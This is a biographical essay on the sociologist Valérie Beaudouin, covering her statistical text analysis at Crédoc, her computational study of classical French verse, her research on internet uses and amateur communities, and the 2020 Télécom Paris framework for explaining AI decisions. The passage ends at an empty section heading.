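# Valérie Beaudouin: from text statistics and telecom research to the sociology of AI

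## Training in statistics and the computer analysis of texts

Valérie Beaudouin is a French sociologist who trained as a statistician and earned a doctorate in the language sciences. She began with the computer analysis of texts, first survey answers and then classical verse, and went on to study what people do with the internet. More recently she has worked on artificial intelligence, studying how to explain an algorithm's decisions to the people they affect and "AI ethics" as a field of activity. Most of the dates below come from two pages published by a French engineering school: the undated profile Télécom Paris' *Valérie Beaudouin* and the testimonial Télécom Paris' *#TélécomiennesInTech* (2021).

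- 1991: degree from ENSAE, the French national school of statistics and economic administration
- 1990s: work at Crédoc, a research centre that studies living conditions and consumption
- 2000: doctorate from EHESS, the School for Advanced Studies in the Social Sciences in Paris
- until 2008: head of a laboratory on the uses of technology at France Télécom, the telephone company
- 2018: HDR in sociology, the French qualification to direct research, from Université Paris Descartes
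- by March 2021: professor of sociology at Télécom Paris
- afterwards: director of studies, the professorial rank, at EHESS

### Survey answers at Crédoc

Neither page gives the year she joined Crédoc. By December 1991 she had written a report for the centre with five others, *Nature et traitement statistique des données textuelles* (Aucouturier, Beaudouin et al., 1991), on words as statistical data. Saadi Lahlou directed the research, which grew out of a working group he had run at ENSAE in 1990–91. That was Beaudouin's last year there, so she probably first came across the method as a student. She and Lahlou wrote a longer report together in 1993, and by October of that year he had moved to the electricity company EDF.

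Crédoc wanted the method for open questions, which people answer in their own words. Until then, coders had read the answers and sorted them by hand under headings. Beaudouin and Lahlou pointed out in *L'analyse lexicale* (1993) that this was slow and expensive, and that the result depended heavily on the headings and the coder. The alternative was to turn each answer into a row of numbers in a table, with one column for every word the respondents used. In their example, a respondent said "le beurre est dangereux" (butter is dangerous), so that row has a 1 under each of the four words and a 0 everywhere else.

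A small case from Lahlou (1994), in *L'analyse lexicale*, an article for ENSAE alumni, makes the next step clear. Crédoc had asked 2,000 people what "eating well" made them think of. Here are four of the answers in translation, with six of the word roots they contain:

| Answer | fruit | vegetable | meat | good | cook | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, vegetables, meat or fish, cereals, dairy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
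| Meat, fruit, vegetables, bread, a glass of red, cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good cooking at home with natural products | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A good French feed, home-cooked dishes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two answers have six roots each and share three of them. Those roots are rare in the survey as a whole, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance, and the program places the two answers close together. Two answers can also be grouped together without sharing any meaningful words if other answers overlap with both. This is why "a hearty meal with starter, main dish and dessert" was grouped with a list of salad, meat, vegetables and fruit.

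With thousands of answers, the table is enormous and almost entirely zeros, and Crédoc's first program, SPAD.Text, handled it poorly. It built groups from the bottom up by merging similar answers. Small groups formed early around stock phrases, then absorbed largely unrelated answers. Crédoc therefore switched to ALCESTE, a program by Max Reinert of the CNRS, the national research organisation, which works from the top down. ALCESTE first cuts the text into units of two or three lines, reduces words to their roots, sets aside articles, pronouns and other grammatical words, and keeps the remaining words that occur more than three times. It then puts all the units in one class and finds the axis along which their vocabulary differs most. It splits the class in two along that axis, then repeats the operation on the largest remaining class, up to a limit of twelve classes. Units that fit nowhere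 stay unclassified.

Finally, the program lists the words that are over-represented in each class, using a chi-squared test with a threshold of 2.7 (roughly a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm for any single word). The analyst still has to decide what each class is about. Beaudouin and Lahlou complained that even in the new program a few rare words produced tiny parasitic classes, which came back in another form when those words were removed.

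An experiment on breakfast shows both what the method could find and what could mislead it. *Réponse à une question ouverte* (Beaudouin, Lahlou and Yvon, 1993) compared two samples of about a thousand people who had answered the question "An ideal breakfast, what does that make you think of?" One sample answered by telephone and the other, a consumer panel, answered by post. The written answers were longer (18.7 words on average against 15.4) and used 2,370 different words against 874. ALCESTE split the combined answers into two large groups, which Beaudouin and her colleagues named "products" and "context". On the telephone, 95% of people listed products such as coffee, bread, butter and jam, while in writing 62% talked about the setting, such as holidays, family or having time.

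The authors attribute this to the mode of questioning, and above all to time. That is plausible, but the two surveys differed in other ways. The panel consisted only of women, but this cannot explain the gap, since 97% of the women surveyed by telephone also listed products. The postal questionnaire was entirely about breakfast, unlike the telephone survey, but a written pre-test with only the one question had produced the same kind of answer. The pre-test drew on the same panel, however, so it cannot rule out an effect of the panel itself. Panel members filled in a questionnaire every week and received shopping vouchers for it, so some of the richness of the written answers may come from practised and willing respondents.

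In her Crédoc work, Beaudouin paid close attention to how the data were produced. For the 1991 report, the team taped 150 street interviews about eating well to see what is lost between speech and the data file. More than 40% of the people said "I don't know" at least once, a hesitation that interviewers seldom write down. Five people who transcribed the same ten interviews disagreed about the silences. The statistical processing removes more. Telephone and postal answers about breakfast differed in average length until the program dropped rare words, after which both averaged 13.4 words. Adapting a phrase from the sociologist Alain Touraine, Beaudouin and Lahlou wrote that statistics is the enemy of the self.

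### The verse of Corneille and Racine

By 1993 Beaudouin had also tried these programs on a collection by the poet Jules Supervielle and compared the results with a conventional stylistic reading. She then wrote her doctoral thesis on verse. According to the thesis abstract, *Rythme et rime de l'alexandrin classique* (2010), she defended it on 24 January 2000 under the poet and mathematician Jacques Roubaud. The thesis became a book in 2002, *Mètre et rythmes du vers classique. Corneille et Racine*, which covers all the plays of the seventeenth-century dramatists Corneille and Racine, about 80,000 lines.

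Their usual line is the alexandrine, which has twelve syllables in two half-lines of six. Beaudouin took her model of it from the theory of rhythm that Pierre Lusson developed and that he and Roubaud applied to verse. In this theory metre is a hierarchy, and at each level a unit repeats to form the unit above. Beaudouin (2026), in *Théorie du rythme*, slides for an EHESS seminar on rap, writes the whole structure with brackets:

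`([{(......)(......)}{(......)(......)}][{(......)(......)}{(......)(......)}])`

Each dot represents a syllable. Round brackets enclose a half-line, curly brackets a line, square brackets a pair of lines, and the outermost brackets a group of four. The hierarchy goes up to four lines because the full rhyme pattern takes two couplets, one with "feminine" rhymes, which end in a mute e, and one with "masculine" rhymes, which do not.

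To test ideas about rhythm on so many lines, Beaudouin and François Yvon, her co-author on the breakfast study, built a program that they called the *métromètre*, or metrometer. It joined a syntactic parser by Patrick Constant to a program by Yvon that turns spelling into sounds, and added the special rules of verse. For every line it produced a phonetic transcription, cut it into syllables, and attached labels to each one: its vowel, the part of speech, the place in the word, and whether it carries an accent. A line from Racine's *Phèdre* ("I saw him, I blushed, I turned pale at the sight of him") comes out like this:

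| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable | Je | le | vis, | je | rou- | gis, | je | pâ- | lis | à | sa | vue |
| Accent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program had to count the e of *je* and *le* as a syllable here, but not the e at the end of *vue*. It also had to distinguish the verbs and the noun, which take an accent on their last syllable, from the pronouns and the preposition, which take none. The next line of the play, "Un trouble s'éleva dans mon âme éperdue", is harder. The final e of *trouble* counts because a consonant follows, while the final e of *âme* is dropped before a vowel. The first half of that line is coded 010001, but Beaudouin groups it with the regular pattern 010101, so her categories are somewhat broader than their labels.

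Her working hypothesis was that the rhythm of verse comes only from a particular arrangement of ordinary language. She relied on the counts to show whether the line has two halves and whether French metre depends on accent. The twelve syllables, however, were an input, since the program included the rules for counting them. The counts did show the two halves. The sixth and twelfth syllables always end a word, never contain a mute e, and always belong to a noun, verb or other full word. The accent in those places follows from this, so no separate "verse accent" is needed. None of this is inevitable in French. In an 1872 poem that Beaudouin uses for contrast, Rimbaud wrote "Nous la voulons ! Industriels, princes, sénats", where the sixth syllable falls in the middle of *Industriels*.

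Inside the half-lines there are tendencies only. The slides give the share of each accent pattern for first and second half-lines, over 74,917 lines, and also for lines about love and lines about death:

| Pattern | First half | Second half | Love | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001001 | 24% | 32% | 25% | 30% |
| 010101 | 37% | 38% | 38% | 39% |
| Other | 39% | 30% | 37% | 31% |

The second half of the line is more regular. To compare love and death, Beaudouin returned to the statistical methods of the Crédoc years, using vocabulary to sort the lines into classes and then testing whether the classes differed in rhythm. They did, and the probability of getting such a difference by chance was below 2 in 10 to the power of 96. But in a corpus of this size almost any real difference will be statistically significant, and this one is only five or six percentage points. In Racine's tragedies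 from *Andromaque* to *Phèdre* it shrinks further, to 31% against 34% for the pattern 001001, which suggests that part of the wider gap reflects differences between authors or between comedy and tragedy. Love also tends to appear in dialogue on stage and death in reports of events, so it is unclear whether the theme or the dramatic form explains the difference. In the closing advice of the slides, Beaudouin warns against mistaking correlation for causation.

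In a long review of the book, *Valérie Beaudouin. — Mètre et rythmes du vers classique. Corneille et Racine*, Purnelle (2004) called this chapter the most adventurous and gave the highest praise to the one on rhyme. French handbooks grade rhymes as poor, sufficient or rich by counting the sounds that two words share. Beaudouin instead grouped the words that the two poets actually rhymed: if A rhymes with B and B with C, all three belong to one network. She then examined how much words with each type of ending had to share in order to rhyme. Words ending in -é must also share the consonant before the vowel. She explains that French has so many of these words, especially participles, that matching the vowel alone would be too easy. Other endings don't require the extra consonant. She proposes calling a rhyme "sufficient" if it shares as much as the poets' rhymes on that ending mostly did, "poor"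 if it shares less and "rich" if it shares more.

Purnelle thought this a major advance on a long-stalled question, though he wished she had dropped the old names, since a "poor" rhyme had evidently been good enough for the poet who used it. He also discussed three rare exceptions to the rule about -é, which the thesis abstract states without exceptions. His other reservations concern the data. The texts came from editions in modern spelling, which matters for rhyme. The metrometer analysed one line at a time, so it handled syntax poorly where a sentence continued past the end of a line. Most of the book pools Corneille and Racine into a single "classical verse". Purnelle noted that Beaudouin had admitted most of these limits herself.

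She has continued this work alongside her sociology. A chapter on metre and machines appeared in *Plotting Poetry* (2021), a collection that Purnelle edited with Anne-Sophie Bories and Hugues Marchal. In 2025 she edited a book by Roubaud on the early history of the alexandrine.

### Oulipo

Beaudouin also belongs to Oulipo, the "workshop of potential literature" that François Le Lionnais and Raymond Queneau founded in 1960. Its members, writers and mathematicians, invent formal constraints and write under them. Nobody can apply to join; according to the BnF's *L'Oulipo*, a guide from the French national library, the group elects new members unanimously and for life. Roubaud was a member, and Bernard Cerquiglini, who sat on her thesis jury, had joined in 1995, according to Drunken Boat's *Oulipo at 45*. Beaudouin joined in 2003 and, according to Télécom Paris, has managed the group's website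 and finances since March of that year. In 2008 she invented a constraint called "Double-sided Morality" or "Double Morality", after the "elementary morality", a fixed poetic form devised by Queneau. The 1991 Crédoc report, which she co-wrote, had already opened with an epigraph from Queneau, an axiom of geometry rewritten with words in place of points and sentences in place of lines.

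## Studies of internet uses at France Télécom and Télécom Paris

After Crédoc, Beaudouin joined research and development at France Télécom, where she turned to the sociology of uses. This French research tradition studies what people actually do with a technology rather than what its designers intended. *Social Networks Sites*, a French article on how to study such sites, warns against confusing potential uses with actual ones. It recommends studying both the technical constraints of a service and the practices that develop on it.

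France Télécom had a practical interest in such research because it had to decide which internet services to build and could not infer its customers' habits from the technology. Beaudouin headed its "Uses, Creativity, Ergonomics" laboratory until 2008. The laboratory later became SENSE, part of Orange Labs (France Télécom took the name of its brand, Orange), and Télécom Paris describes the laboratory's purpose as applying the human sciences to innovation. According to Raibaud and Paris (2005), in *Havre de créativité au cœur de l'entreprise*, another team at France Télécom R&D, the Studio Créatif, invented many ideas and illustrated them to get people to react. Beaudouin's studies, by contrast, start from services that people were already using.

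Her official profile does not give the year she joined France Télécom. Her first article on internet uses dates from 1999 and her study of the company's intranet from 2001, so she had probably joined by about 2000.

### The company intranet

An intranet is an internal web that only a firm's employees can see. Around 2000, many large firms were setting one up while also changing how they organised work and managed know-how. *Creativity and rationalization in using company intranets* (2001), which Beaudouin wrote with colleagues for the journal *Sociologie du travail*, distinguishes two kinds of productivity in how France Télécom's intranet was used. Roughly, an intranet can help a firm standardise and speed up its work, or it can let employees publish and discuss things nobody had asked them to.

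The article examines how creativity and rationalization are connected by looking at who publishes and consults sites and how often people take part in the discussion forums. It finds that the two sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes call for compromise, and that there is a series of tensions in how employees use the intranet. Counts of this kind measure how much employees read, write and discuss, but they don't show whether someone opened a site out of curiosity or because a manager expected it. That matters because the article is also about people's reasons for adopting the intranet.

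### Newsgroups and personal sites

Beaudouin wrote her 1999 article with Julia Velkovska, a sociologist with whom she would later study AI. It appeared in *Réseaux*, a French journal on communication, and an English version followed as Beaudouin and Velkovska (2000), *Structuring a communication space on the Internet*. The article concerns a newsgroup, a public written discussion, in which subscribers to the internet provider Cyberia helped each other. On the internet of the time, people could conduct relationships only in writing. They had to put into words what tone of voice, gestures and clothes convey in person, so a researcher could see in the messages much that usually remains implicit.

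Some participants answered questions and led the discussion, others asked questions, and others only read, though anyone could change role. Most of those who took part also had a personal website with a list of links, a way to write to the author and a visit counter, but seldom much about the author's private self. Beaudouin and Velkovska could observe all of this, but not the private exchanges by email and instant messaging, which the interviews helped them understand. A retired man of 59 said the newsgroup was not enough when he wanted to get to know someone from it. By email, he said, "you talk about any and everything", and he gradually pieced together a picture of the other person. The researchers therefore treated the newsgroup, the personal sites and the private messages as parts of one communication space.

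In 2000 Beaudouin and the sociologist Christian Licoppe studied music lovers who had made their own websites. Their work on such sites led to the article *La construction electronique du social* (Licoppe and Beaudouin, 2002). Beaudouin (2018) recalls in her HDR dissertation, *Forme des collectifs en ligne et écriture numérique*, that twelve years later more than half of the sites had vanished and the others had changed completely. The researchers had saved copies, but these were no longer good enough to reconstruct the originals.

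She had meanwhile measured this kind of loss on a much larger scale. Beaudouin, Fleury and Pasquier (2004), in *Les pages personnelles comme terrain d'expérimentation*, proposed that a personal website works like a draft, which its author keeps revising while learning how to make one. The audience-measurement company NetValue, a partner of France Télécom R&D, supplied the addresses of 101,426 personal pages that about a thousand internet users had visited between January and June 2000. In March 2001 the researchers tried to download them all:

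| Host | Pages visited | Gone by March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanadoo | 16,791 | 23% |
| Multimania | 20,864 | 27% |
| Free | 19,192 | 51% |
| Infonie | 1,975 | 95% |
| Citeweb | 1,638 | 100% |
| All hosts | 101,426 | 40% |

The 40% total counts around 8,500 error pages as lost. The article includes these in the 69,579 pages it describes as correctly retrieved, which would put the loss at 31%.

This figure supports the idea of the draft less than it seems to. Citeweb had closed down, so the loss of its pages is not evidence of what their authors did, and the researchers acknowledge that hosts' commercial policies and download problems explain part of the other differences. Abandoning a page is also different from revising it. The clearest sign of revision was a redirection to a new address, but only about 3,500 pages had one, and in half of those cases the author had acquired a domain name.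 The researchers could not count pages that had changed without moving, since they had no copies from the time of the visits. They considered the hypothesis only partly confirmed by the disappearances and redirections.

They also followed a few sites over time. One man's home page had his name in the title and covered the town of Carcassonne, the Canal du Midi and his collection of miniature bottles. A year later, it covered only the bottles, and his name was gone from the title. The writer François Bon moved his site from one free host to another and then to its own address, Remue.net, while its focus shifted from his name to contemporary literature. The researchers suggest that search engines encouraged this change because they favour a site's subject over its author. They chose these cases as typical examples, so the cases illustrate the change but don't show how common it was.

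For the pages that survived, a program counted pronouns, links, images, fonts and HTML elements. Based on these counts, 44% of the pages visited were elaborate, 28% were rudimentary and 15% mainly directed visitors elsewhere. The elaborate pages included those in which the writer addressed visitors directly and talked about "me" (28% of all pages visited) and impersonal ones (16%).

The counts were harder to interpret than to make. The corpus contained more than 7,000 colours, which the researchers found no way to group. If a page specified no font, its author might not have known how to choose one or might have deliberately left the choice to the visitor's browser. The researchers tried to reduce this ambiguity by looking at which features occurred together. This makes a guess about the author's skill more plausible, but only the author could have said what he or she intended.

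### Amateur film critics

It is also unclear when Beaudouin joined Télécom Paris, then known as Télécom ParisTech. She was there by 2013, when she began to share responsibility for the school's research partnership with the French national library, the BnF. As part of her work on amateurs there, she also studied film criticism with Dominique Pasquier, a sociologist at the CNRS (not the Marie Pasquier of the 2004 article). Their first article on the subject was Pasquier and Beaudouin (2014), *Organisation et hiérarchisation des mondes de la critique amateur cinéphile*.

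*Forms of contribution and contributors' profiles* (2017) applied text mining to 40,000 reviews that 18,000 people had posted on a French film website. It found two strongly contrasting ways of writing a review, one centred on the film and the other on how the viewer received it. The more reviews people posted, the closer their writing came to the norms of professional criticism. A companion study, *Forms and modes of critique*, compared 40,000 amateur reviews with 2,300 by professionals. Amateurs and professionals differed in the films they chose and the ratings they gave, and some amateurs' reviews centred on reception and emotion.

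The 2017 article uses the result to argue against the idea that online amateurs could undermine the established hierarchies of cultural judgement, because the people who contribute most are the ones who most resemble the critics they might have displaced. The article concludes that regular practice influences the reviews, but people who already wrote like critics may have been more inclined to continue. Contributors had posted only about two reviews on average, so the comparison is between many occasional writers and a smaller group who stayed. Interviews with regular reviewers, for instance about whether they had read professional criticism before they began, could help to separate learning from selection.

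### The First World War online

The partnership with the BnF, called the Bibli-Lab, began because the library's online public had become much larger than the public in its reading rooms and could no longer be understood through questionnaires and interviews alone. Beaudouin co-directed and then directed the partnership for Télécom ParisTech between 2013 and 2018. One of its projects, which ran from 2013 to 2016 and also included the BDIC, a library of contemporary history, studied what happens to digitised documents after they leave a library's website. The project took the First World War as its case because two researchers, Philippe Chevallier and Muriel Amar, had noticed that many visitors to Gallica, the BnF's digital library, came from a single forum about the war, Pages 14-18.

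Beaudouin led the part about the forum and its surroundings, which she and the computer scientist Zeynep Pehlivan reported in *Cartographie de la Grande Guerre sur le Web* (2016). After her experience with the music sites, she preferred to work from the BnF's web archive. Librarians chose the websites and robots copied them. The first collection, in November 2013, had 41 sites. The study mainly used a collection from a year later, which had 555. The increase came more from the librarians' search than from growth in the web itself, because they had started with the official sites and found the personal ones gradually. French law allows people to consult the archive only inside the BnF and other authorised institutions, so Pehlivan extracted the links between sites at a workstation there.

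A program then drew the sites as points and the links as lines. Official institutions formed one pole of the map and amateurs the other, with a dense network of amateur sites around the forum. Archives and digital libraries had an unusual position, as stores of documents. The map left out social networks and treated all links alike. Since a link may be a reference, a sign of friendship or a criticism, Beaudouin read the main sites to see what the links meant.

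The second body of data was 400,000 messages posted on the forum over about ten years. Just 0.22% of the contributors wrote a quarter of them. The forum had at least 15,000 registered members, and if all of them had posted, 0.22% would be about thirty people. The messages contain no trace of people who only read, who may make up more than 90% of a forum's public. Beaudouin could not understand the forum from reading it alone, because members used abbreviations for regiments, war diaries and archives. She began to understand it after she followed advice given on the forum and traced the war records of two relatives.

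She and Chevallier also held twelve interviews, each lasting one to three hours. They asked people to comment on the map, which helped identify missing sites and explain the position of others. The structure of the network only partly matched how its members saw it. The interviews also revealed work that leaves no public trace, such as private messages, reading, and visits to archives and battlefields.

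In the interviews, people explained above all what they valued. The long-standing members had learned to do archival research by helping each other, and they expected newcomers to give something back. A moderator complained that some people came to the forum as if to the grocer's, got their answer and left without a thank-you. Others missed the early years, when few documents were online and people had to pool what they had. A former moderator said that a beginner can now find everything on Gallica. According to Chemins de mémoire, a French government website on remembrance, the team attributes the public's involvement in the war's commemoration to access to digitised archives, mutual help and a network of amateur historians. The interviews suggest that access to digitised archives partly undermines mutual help, since people who can easily find documents need each other less.

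This account of the newcomers comes largely from people who found them annoying. Beaudouin had trouble finding interviewees and reached members through the forum's founder and moderators. She spoke to some recent members who seldom posted, but the complaints she quotes come mainly from a current moderator and a former one.

The amateurs were also disappointed with academic historians. They had borrowed the historians' methods but said the historians seldom answered them. *The Commemoration of the First World War on the Web*, which Beaudouin wrote with Lionel Maurel of the BDIC, examines the map, the forum and the online spread of a photographic collection. It similarly concludes that networks of amateurs with few ties to institutions did much to circulate the institutions' documents. In 2018 Beaudouin, Chevallier and Maurel edited a book on the whole project, *Le web français de la Grande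 Guerre*.

### The HDR and the 2021 testimony

The study of the forum became the main part of her HDR, which she defended on 14 December 2018, with the sociologist Olivier Martin as her sponsor and Dominique Pasquier on the jury. In it, Beaudouin objects to "big data" studies in which researchers apply models without being able to interpret the results, and to interview studies in which they rely on a few cases without knowing whether these are typical. Her answer is to move back and forth between methods, so that an idea from one can be tested with another.

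She also returns to a pattern that she and Velkovska had observed in the Cyberia newsgroup. Members of online groups divide their activity between a shared space with strict rules, personal pages where they can speak in their own voice, and private exchanges. Because she found this in several groups, she thinks it may be a condition for such groups to exist. That is hard to establish without also studying groups that failed, since all her cases had lasted long enough for someone to study them.

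On 26 March 2021, Télécom Paris published a video interview with her in a campaign on the place of women in digital technology, featuring seven of its "emblematic figures". According to Télécom Paris' *Testimonial of a woman emblematic of the digital world*, she discusses why she chose the digital field and the school, the male majority, sexist biases and the 27% share of women in the sector. The written presentation lists these topics but not her answers. Her HDR also touches on gender, describing the forum's public as mostly men over 40 and citing Pasquier's finding that among secondary-school pupils a consuming passion is rarer in girls and carries a stigma. By the time of the video, Télécom Paris listed her as a member of its Operational AI Ethics programme.

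## The 2020 framework for explaining AI decisions

Beaudouin began working on how to explain AI decisions as part of Operational AI Ethics, which Télécom Paris presented as a new initiative in April 2020. It brings together applied mathematics, statistics, computer science, economics, law and sociology. According to Télécom Paris' *Operational AI Ethics*, it aims to get beyond "the big principles" to the working conditions of particular industries, such as finance and health. Her colleagues there included the machine learning researcher Florence d'Alché-Buc, the economist David Bounie, and Winston Maxwell, a former law-firm partner who coordinates the group. She probably stayed connected to the group after she left her post at the school, since the undated team list on Télécom Paris' *AI and sustainability* names her as a visiting professor.

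On 16 April 2021, Télécom Paris posted a notice of Beaudouin's interview with *Capital*, a French business magazine. It introduces her as a sociology professor who teaches ethics in a *mastère*, a specialised postgraduate course. The course was apparently for students of data science, since the school filed the notice under that heading. The headline, in translation, is "We should move from big data to smart data", which is close to her objection to "big data" studies in her HDR.

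The programme's first report, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, by Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, is dated 18 March 2020. It sets out a method for deciding how much explanation an AI system should provide, to whom and in what form. A four-page version, *Identifying the "right" level of explanation in a given situation* (2020), passed peer review for a workshop on human-centred AI that September.

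Beaudouin is listed first among the nine authors, but the order is alphabetical and doesn't indicate how much she contributed. The paper lists sociology among the disciplines the subject needs, yet describes its own method as technical, legal and economic. Its approach to costs draws on a 2017 book by Maxwell. Its attention to the audience of an explanation resembles Beaudouin's earlier usage studies, but could equally have come from James Eagan, a co-author who works on human-computer interaction.

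The title page of *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* lists Beaudouin in LTCI, the school's information-processing laboratory, and Isabelle Bloch, who works on image analysis, in i3, an institute for the study of innovation. But the paper's record in HAL, the French open archive, lists Beaudouin in sociology, within economics and social sciences, and Bloch in the image department. Beaudouin's official profile places her in i3, so the title page probably swapped their affiliations.

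### Global and local explanations

The authors define explainability as the capacity to make an algorithm comprehensible to a person, and treat "interpretability", the word data scientists prefer, as a synonym. Transparency is different, because a company can publish source code that hardly anyone understands. Explanation makes such information intelligible, so it is easier to hold someone accountable for what the system does.

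A global explanation covers how a system works as a whole. In ordinary cases it can resemble a car's user manual, describing the system's purpose, the data behind it, its accuracy and its limits. An example in the paper is a 2016 Wisconsin judgment that required a written warning about the limitations of COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending that Beaudouin later studied.

A local explanation covers why a system reached one particular decision. Following a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and others, the authors want it to answer at least one of these questions:

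- Which factors mattered most?
- Would the result have been different if one of those factors had been different?
- Why did the system treat two apparently similar cases differently, or two dissimilar ones alike?

American banks have long had to answer the first question when they refuse a loan. Maxwell and Bertrand's slides presenting the framework, *Identifying the 'right' level of explainability*, reproduce a sample refusal letter that gives four reasons for the applicant's low score: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report.

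A "counterfactual" explanation answers the second question by finding the smallest change that would have led to a different result. It is usually more useful when the change is something the person can act on. A refused loan applicant can do more with learning that a higher income would have been enough than with learning that they would have needed to live in another country. But the answer to "Would I have got the loan if I were a man?" can also be useful, because it may reveal discrimination.

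### Context and technical tools

The method has three steps. The first is to describe the context, which the authors divide into four factors:

- **Audience:** who receives the explanation, how expert they are and how much time they have
- **Impact:** what harm the algorithm could cause, and how an explanation might help
- **Regulation:** what the law requires and which fundamental rights are at stake
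- **Operation:** whether the system needs explanations to pass safety certification or to gain its users' trust

Operational and legal needs for explanations can differ. A hospital may pay for explanations because its radiologists want them. A system's customers and suppliers have less reason to pay for explanations that protect other people, for instance from hidden discrimination, so the authors conclude that regulation has to ensure these are provided.

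The law can also rule out a technology before anyone looks at the tools. French public authorities that use an algorithm to make a decision about an individual must disclose, on request, the parameters and their weights in that person's case. In 2018 the French Constitutional Court barred them from basing such a decision solely on an algorithm that changes its own rules without human control and validation.

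The second step is to see which explanations are technically possible. For a neural network, whose internal parameters mean almost nothing to a human reader, most tools work "post hoc", that is, after the decision. One of the first was LIME, from 2016. Suppose that a model *f* has refused a loan. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the application, with a different income in one and different debts in another, and runs them all through *f*. It then fits a much simpler model *g*, such as a short weighted sum, to the results. It chooses the *g* for which this total is smallest:

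`error of g compared with f near this application + complexity of g`

The weights in *g* are the explanation. If income has a large weight and age a small one, income mattered more to this decision, as far as *g* can show. A later method, Kernel-SHAP, keeps this approach but adds conditions that leave only one possible set of weights.

Saliency maps are common for images. They measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel, and so indicate which parts of the picture mattered. If a classifier mistakes dogs for wolves, a saliency map may show that the classifier relies on the snow in the background.

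Beaudouin and her co-authors call methods like LIME "an educated guess", with no guarantee that the explanation matches what the model does, and note doubts about how reliable saliency maps are. The alternative is to build explainability into the system from the start. In "hybrid" AI, for instance, rules written by experts can filter the output of a neural network, or medical knowledge can direct it to the relevant part of a scan.

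### The seven costs

The third step is to choose the global and local explanations, taking their costs into account. The authors identify seven kinds:

| Cost | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Design | Developers have to build the explanation function, and no single approach suits every application |
| Lower accuracy | Users may prefer a weaker model because it is easier to explain |
| Creating and storing logs | Records of each decision take up space and may conflict with privacy law |
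| Trade secrets | Disclosure interferes with a company's property and may weaken competition |
| Conflict with other policies | Fraudsters who know how a detection system works can evade it |
| Less freedom in later decisions | Whoever gives a reason is implicitly bound to apply it again |
| Slower innovation | Explanation is one more requirement to meet before a product reaches the market |

They consider an explanation worthwhile when its total benefits to society exceed its total costs to society. They set a more demanding standard for the ideal explanation, which is the one with the largest difference between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short explanation has benefits of 10 and costs of 2, while a full one has benefits of 12 and costs of 9. Both are worthwhile, but the short one is closer to the ideal because its net gain is 8 rather than 3.

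I would add an eighth cost, misplaced trust.

A convincing explanation can lead someone to accept a wrong decision. The 2020 report mentions that people may rely too much on a system that seldom fails, but does not list this as a cost of explaining. Maxwell and Bertrand later addressed the problem and suggested, among other things, having users reach their own answer before seeing the algorithm's.

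### A car and a bank

One of the framework's examples is a semi-autonomous car that fails to recognise a cyclist. The driver has very little time to intervene and needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist. An investigator who arrives after a crash needs a detailed record of the car's decision-making, and probably its source code, to find out why it did not slow down.

The investigator's version is expensive mainly because of the logs. The paper cites a proposal for a flight recorder for autonomous systems, which in a car could store only the last three hours of driving. That would cover most crashes, but it wouldn't show whether the car had been failing to detect cyclists for weeks. Storing logs for longer would cost more and keep more data about people's movements.

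The driver's version is cheap, but harder to provide than the example suggests, because a car that has failed to detect a cyclist usually can't report the failure. It could display everything it has detected and leave the driver to notice what is missing. The paper also mentions "safety cages", which trigger an alert when the input is unlike the network's training data. Such an alert would prompt the driver to take over without explaining why.

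The paper's main example of lost accuracy is money laundering. It cites estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and that existing controls lead to the seizure of less than 1% of that money. Banks could detect more with better AI, but they give explainability as one reason for not introducing it. World GDP was about 85 trillion dollars in 2020, so seizing one more percentage point of the criminal money would recover between 8.5 and 17 billion dollars a year, a large sum to lose if a demand for full explanations prevents it.

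These figures show the size of the problem but not how much accuracy an explainable model would lose. Once an alert is raised, investigators and courts have to act on it, which is easier if they understand it. The calculation also omits the harm to customers whose legitimate transfers a bank blocks by mistake. The claim about the banks' reasons comes from the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms.

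The four factors suggest a compromise here. A bank's analyst needs the main reasons for an alert, but the customer should not receive details that would help criminals avoid future alerts. A regulator could examine the whole system in confidence. Beaudouin and her co-authors attributed the conflict between accuracy and explainability largely to developers having built most algorithms for accuracy alone, and they expected hybrid methods to reduce it.

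### Explanation as a right

Many people would reject the cost-benefit rule altogether because they think anyone subject to a decision deserves reasons for it, whatever the cost. Maxwell and Bertrand include this view in their slides, quoting the legal scholar Emily Berman, who describes each individual as "open to argument and persuasion" and deserving of reasoned explanations. If an algorithm wrongly flags a woman for benefit fraud, her claim to an explanation is no weaker because logs are expensive or because few other people are in her position. Adding up social benefits can miss this, since small savings for many people may outweigh a serious wrong to one.

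Two of the court cases in the 2020 report support the objection. In 2017 a federal court in Texas found that teachers in Houston had to be able to check the scores an algorithm had given them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague objected to a Dutch system for predicting social security fraud, partly because people could not challenge its risk reports without an explanation. In the report's account, both judgments rest on the individual's ability to contest the result. The Dutch court did weigh interests, but it used a proportionality test, which asks whether an interference with someone's rights is justified, rather than adding up everyone's gains and losses.

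Beaudouin and colleagues allow for such rights. Regulation is one of their four factors, and they weigh costs and benefits where the law has not settled what form an explanation should take. But they also write that laws generally impose explanations when the collective benefits exceed the costs, which would make the right itself the result of a cost-benefit calculation.

They argue that people can list a benefit and score its relative importance even if they cannot quantify it. For costs, they suggest scores of low, medium or high. This keeps things like dignity or the chance to appeal in the comparison, but it does not settle how many "medium" costs outweigh a "high" benefit, or who decides the scores. For risky systems, they discuss having the operator write an impact assessment and defend it before an independent regulator with powers to audit and penalise. The regulator's review would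 be a real check, but the operator, who would bear many of the costs, would still make the first assessment.

The rule is therefore more convincing for choosing between forms of explanation than for deciding whether someone gets one at all.

### Changes in law and research since 2020

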